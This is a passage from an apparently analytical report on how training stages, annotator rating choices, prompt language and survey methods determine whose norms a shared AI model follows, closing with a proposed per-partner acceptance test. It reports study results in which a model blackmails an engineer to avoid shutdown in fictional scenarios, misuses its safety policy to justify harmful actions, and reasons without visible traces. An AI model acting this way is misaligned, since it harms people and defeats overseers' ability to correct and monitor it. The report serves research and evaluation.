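| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% → 52% | 82% → 74% |

Only Aryabhatta gained any knowledge of India, and it lost more knowledge about the United States than it gained about India. The test had just 46 questions on India and 20 on the United States, so a few unusual questions could sway the result. But the Indian models also did poorly on etiquette. Given only the country's name, most of them did little better than chance at judging Indian social situations.

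Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this result, because several of the Indian models learned largely from English instructions machine-translated into Hindi. A partner with original texts and its own annotators might therefore do better. Laws also differ from customs in that a partner can spell them out in worked examples, but the trained model is likely to revert to the base model's behavior wherever those examples leave gaps.

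### Which training stage counts most

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced when a model acquires its opinions. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters, and at regular intervals asked each one 550 open questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 topics. GPT-4o classified every reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised tuning changed the replies quickly. When the smaller Llama model was trained on real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after only 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, the probability of a supportive reply rose by 0.15 instead. Developers normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

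Preference training on two popular datasets then had much less effect, though one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. The preferred and rejected responses in those datasets differ mostly in style, so they contain little information about values.

Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of responses to 9,453 prompts, with the two responses in each pair openly taking opposite sides. The effect of training on these pairs depended on the algorithm. PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, left support for immigration almost unchanged whichever side the data favoured. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, raised support by 0.53 when the data favoured it and the model already leaned that way. When the data favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only partway towards it.

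A partner that supplies the worked examples may therefore gain an advantage that another partner's preference data can't easily reverse. The PPO result also suggests that a real training run may stop far short of the RLHF formula's optimum.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that supervised tuning also dominates in much larger models. The team gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised tuning, then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through later training such as reinforcement learning. The two sets scored similarly on refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The team does not claim that this holds for other companies' models.

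In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reported that filtering out supervised examples with an undesirable property often fails to remove that property from the model. Tracing suspect data and retraining without it may therefore not be enough. Partners may also have to drop examples that don't openly display the unwanted norm.

Earlier training stages can also determine what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences. One set attributed them to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the other took more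 pro-American positions on politics.

If Partner A writes the explanatory documents and Partner B writes the worked examples, A's reasons may determine how the model applies B's examples to new cases. This happens only where the examples can be interpreted in more than one way. In the experiments with the fictional Charter, a few contrary examples were enough to override the documents.

Whether later tuning overwrites earlier norms seems to depend on whether the two conflict. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained small Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and then applied reinforcement learning. The benefits of the documents lasted, and the models kept improving. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which is also one of the constitution's aims. Tuning for an unrelated purpose can do more damage. For example, further training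 on Arabic articles weakened a chat model's refusals of harmful requests. No experiment cited here had one partner's tuning deliberately contradict another's on a binding rule, so partners should expect more overwriting than Kutasov and colleagues saw.

### Rating scales and disagreement among annotators

The design of a rating form can matter more than who fills it in. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model responses on gender-related topics. Each person rated five responses for five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

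The researchers then tuned seven models, with one to fourteen billion parameters, on different versions of these ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The table shows how much each choice changed the models' average toxicity score. The second option in each row left the model more toxic.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | 0.044 |
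| Every rating or the majority's rating | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to the same prompt against one another. For that comparison, the models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Liberals' ratings produced scores on emotional awareness 0.049 higher than conservatives' ratings, and White participants' ratings produced scores 0.046 higher than Black participants'.

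How to handle disagreement between raters deserves the most attention from partners. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untuned models. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, and taking a majority vote by 0.158. Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, probably in part because so few ratings were left. A coalition that discards disputed examples to get "clean" data would lose most of its training signal and the cases it most needs to settle.

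These figures measure how strongly each choice affects the model, but not how faithfully the model follows any group. A partner whose rules permit blunt language might see a fall in toxicity as a loss. Raters within each group also agreed only weakly, scoring between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators who apply one country's manual should agree more closely, so the choice of partner may matter more than the choice of demographic group did here.

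### Whether a model's norms change with the language

The evidence gives little support for the idea that a model will apply French norms in French and British norms in English, so allies may not be able to keep their rules apart simply by writing in their own languages. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models in eleven languages and found that the language of the prompt shifted their answers but did not overcome a bias towards the values of a few countries. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* found that changing the language generally made no statistically significant difference.

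A shift towards one country's values can be misleading, because the model may also have moved towards another's. When Agarwal and colleagues translated their survey questions into Hindi, the Indian models moved 18% closer to India on the cultural map, but they also moved 23% closer to the United States. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found no consistent link between a model's ability in several languages and its fit with the values of the people who speak them.

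None of these studies tested legal rules. A small shift could still matter for a rule with a threshold, because a request might fall just below the threshold in one language and just above it in another. Two officers in the same bilingual force could then get different answers to the same request.

### How far trained norms carry to new situations

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means. In one, the agent is about to be shut down and could blackmail the engineer responsible. The model misbehaved in 22% of tests. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the agent behaved well, the rate fell only to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for the decision, it fell to about 3%.

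Training on a very different kind of data, conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked even better. The model itself has nothing at stake in these conversations. Three million tokens (words and word pieces) of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. They also improved the model's behaviour on a separate, broader assessment, where those scenarios had helped less.

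The reasons behind a norm therefore seem to help a model apply it in new settings. Li and colleagues found something similar when they compared five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety policy to justify harmful actions in 20% of tests with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. Partners who supply only the text of a statute may therefore be leaving out the most useful part, the reasons behind it. This puts a state with classified rules of engagement at a disadvantage, since it may be unable to share its reasons.

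Google DeepMind also combined explanatory documents with worked examples to give Gemini 3 Flash new traits, which held in situations unlike the training. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings from Anthropic are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues improved a few measures in older models by searching for data that generalised well, and most of what they tried first did not generalise well.

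Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model had learned good conduct partly as a trait of the Claude character, and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about fictional AIs when it played another. A partner that renames its derivative model and gives it a new personality could thus weaken norms it meant to keep.

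All of this research involves one developer with one set of aims. Reasons may help less when two partners give good reasons for opposite rules.

### What surveys can measure

To find out whose norms a model follows, researchers often compare its answers with those of people in different countries. GlobalOpinionQA does this with questions from international opinion surveys. One asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In India 70% of respondents called it unacceptable, compared with 16% in the United States, where 47% said it was not a moral issue. The researcher records the probability that the model gives to each answer and measures how similar this distribution is to each country's. Agarwal and colleagues then subtract one similarity from the other:

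$$D = \mathrm{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{India}) - \mathrm{Sim}(\text{model}, \text{US}).$$

A positive $D$ means the model is closer to Indian opinion. The researchers used only the 94 questions on which the two countries differed at least moderately, because the rest could not show whose opinion the model follows. All the global models they could test leaned towards the US, as did two of the five Indian models. The other three looked neutral. When the researchers divided each $D$ by the distance between the two countries on that question, every model leaned towards the US. However, this adjustment gives the most weight to questions on which the countries are fairly close, so the result is weak evidence about their sharpest disagreements.

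Survey answers also vary with how somebody asks. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated their ten questions with 30 versions of the surrounding instructions, in neutral, friendly and combative tones, and ran one version ten times. They then calculated a ratio of noise to signal,

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}},$$

where the terms are the standard deviations across repeated runs, across versions of the instructions and across the twelve models. Above 1, a model's own variation exceeds the typical difference between models. This happened in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42%. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

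The ratio should be read with care because it also rises when the models agree with one another. Partners could instead divide by the difference between their own norms, which is what they need the test to detect. Many of the models tested were small or old, and newer ones may answer more consistently. Still, 25 of 29 rewordings changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable, though usually only slightly on the ten-point scale.

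Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in every version. Those questions distinguish cultures well, so refusals remove information on topics where partners are likely to differ. Rewording a question to get around a refusal can make the results worse. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's original wording, the median ratio for that question was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the original.

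Consistent answers may still not predict a model's behaviour, as the first results from Project Tapestry suggested. Open-ended tests come closer to real use. Bhatia and colleagues let models reply freely and had a judge model classify the replies. Two of the researchers agreed with the judge on 92% of a sample. Kutasov and colleagues gave the model tools and watched what it did. These tests still require interpretation, and judge models can interpret the same constitution differently. Reading the model's written reasoning may not settle the matter either, because Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

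### A partner-by-partner acceptance test

Partners with binding rules need to know whether a model obeys each one, which a similarity score doesn't measure. An acceptance test would check this directly. Each partner writes cases based on its own law, and every partner then labels the possible responses to every case as required, permitted or forbidden. They assign the labels before seeing what the model does, so that nobody can adjust a label to excuse a result.

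The labels show which cases are contested, meaning the partners' permitted sets differ. The report needs a separate line for results on these cases. Suppose two partners test a model on 1,000 cases, and 50 are contested.

| Cases | Number | Complies with Partner A's rules | Complies with Partner B's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested | 950 | 941 (99%) | 941 (99%) |
| Contested | 50 | 50 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
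| All | 1,000 | 991 (99.1%) | 941 (94.1%) |

The average for the two partners is a high 96.6%, even though the model has broken B's rules in every contested case. If the test included 9,000 more uncontested cases and the model succeeded on them at the same rate as on the existing ones, B's overall score would rise to 98.6%, hiding the failure further without any change in the model.

The partners should also count contested cases where at least one response is acceptable to everyone separately from those where none is. A shared model can pass only the first kind. Including the second kind in a pass mark would make the mark impossible to reach, but leaving it out would conceal whose norms the model follows in those cases. The partners should report whose norms it follows and decide who handles such requests instead of the model. If the model is supposed to switch between rulebooks, each test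 case also has to specify whose rules apply.

For each partner, the report should separate forbidden responses the model gave from required responses it failed to give. Otherwise, a model that always refuses could appear compliant. Each partner's own lawyers or officers should grade the replies against that partner's rules, at least in contested cases.

Partners should test the model on each case in several wordings and in every language its users will work in, with the name, instructions and tools it will have in service. One pass is weak evidence when answers vary. If a model complies with each wording 98% of the time, and the results are independent, it will comply with all the wordings of a ten-wording case only about 82% of the time. Partners who care about the worst result should therefore count a case as passed only if the model complies with every wording.

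Running the same cases on the base model and after each stage of training would show where a norm appeared or disappeared. If the base model complied with B's rule and the final model doesn't, the partners can look for the stage where it stopped. They should keep some cases out of all training, and they need to repeat the test whenever anyone tunes the model again.

Even if the model had passed all fifty contested cases, B could be 95% confident only that the true failure rate on similar cases was below about 6%. To lower that limit to 1%, the model would have to pass all of about 300 contested cases that are representative of the requests it will receive.
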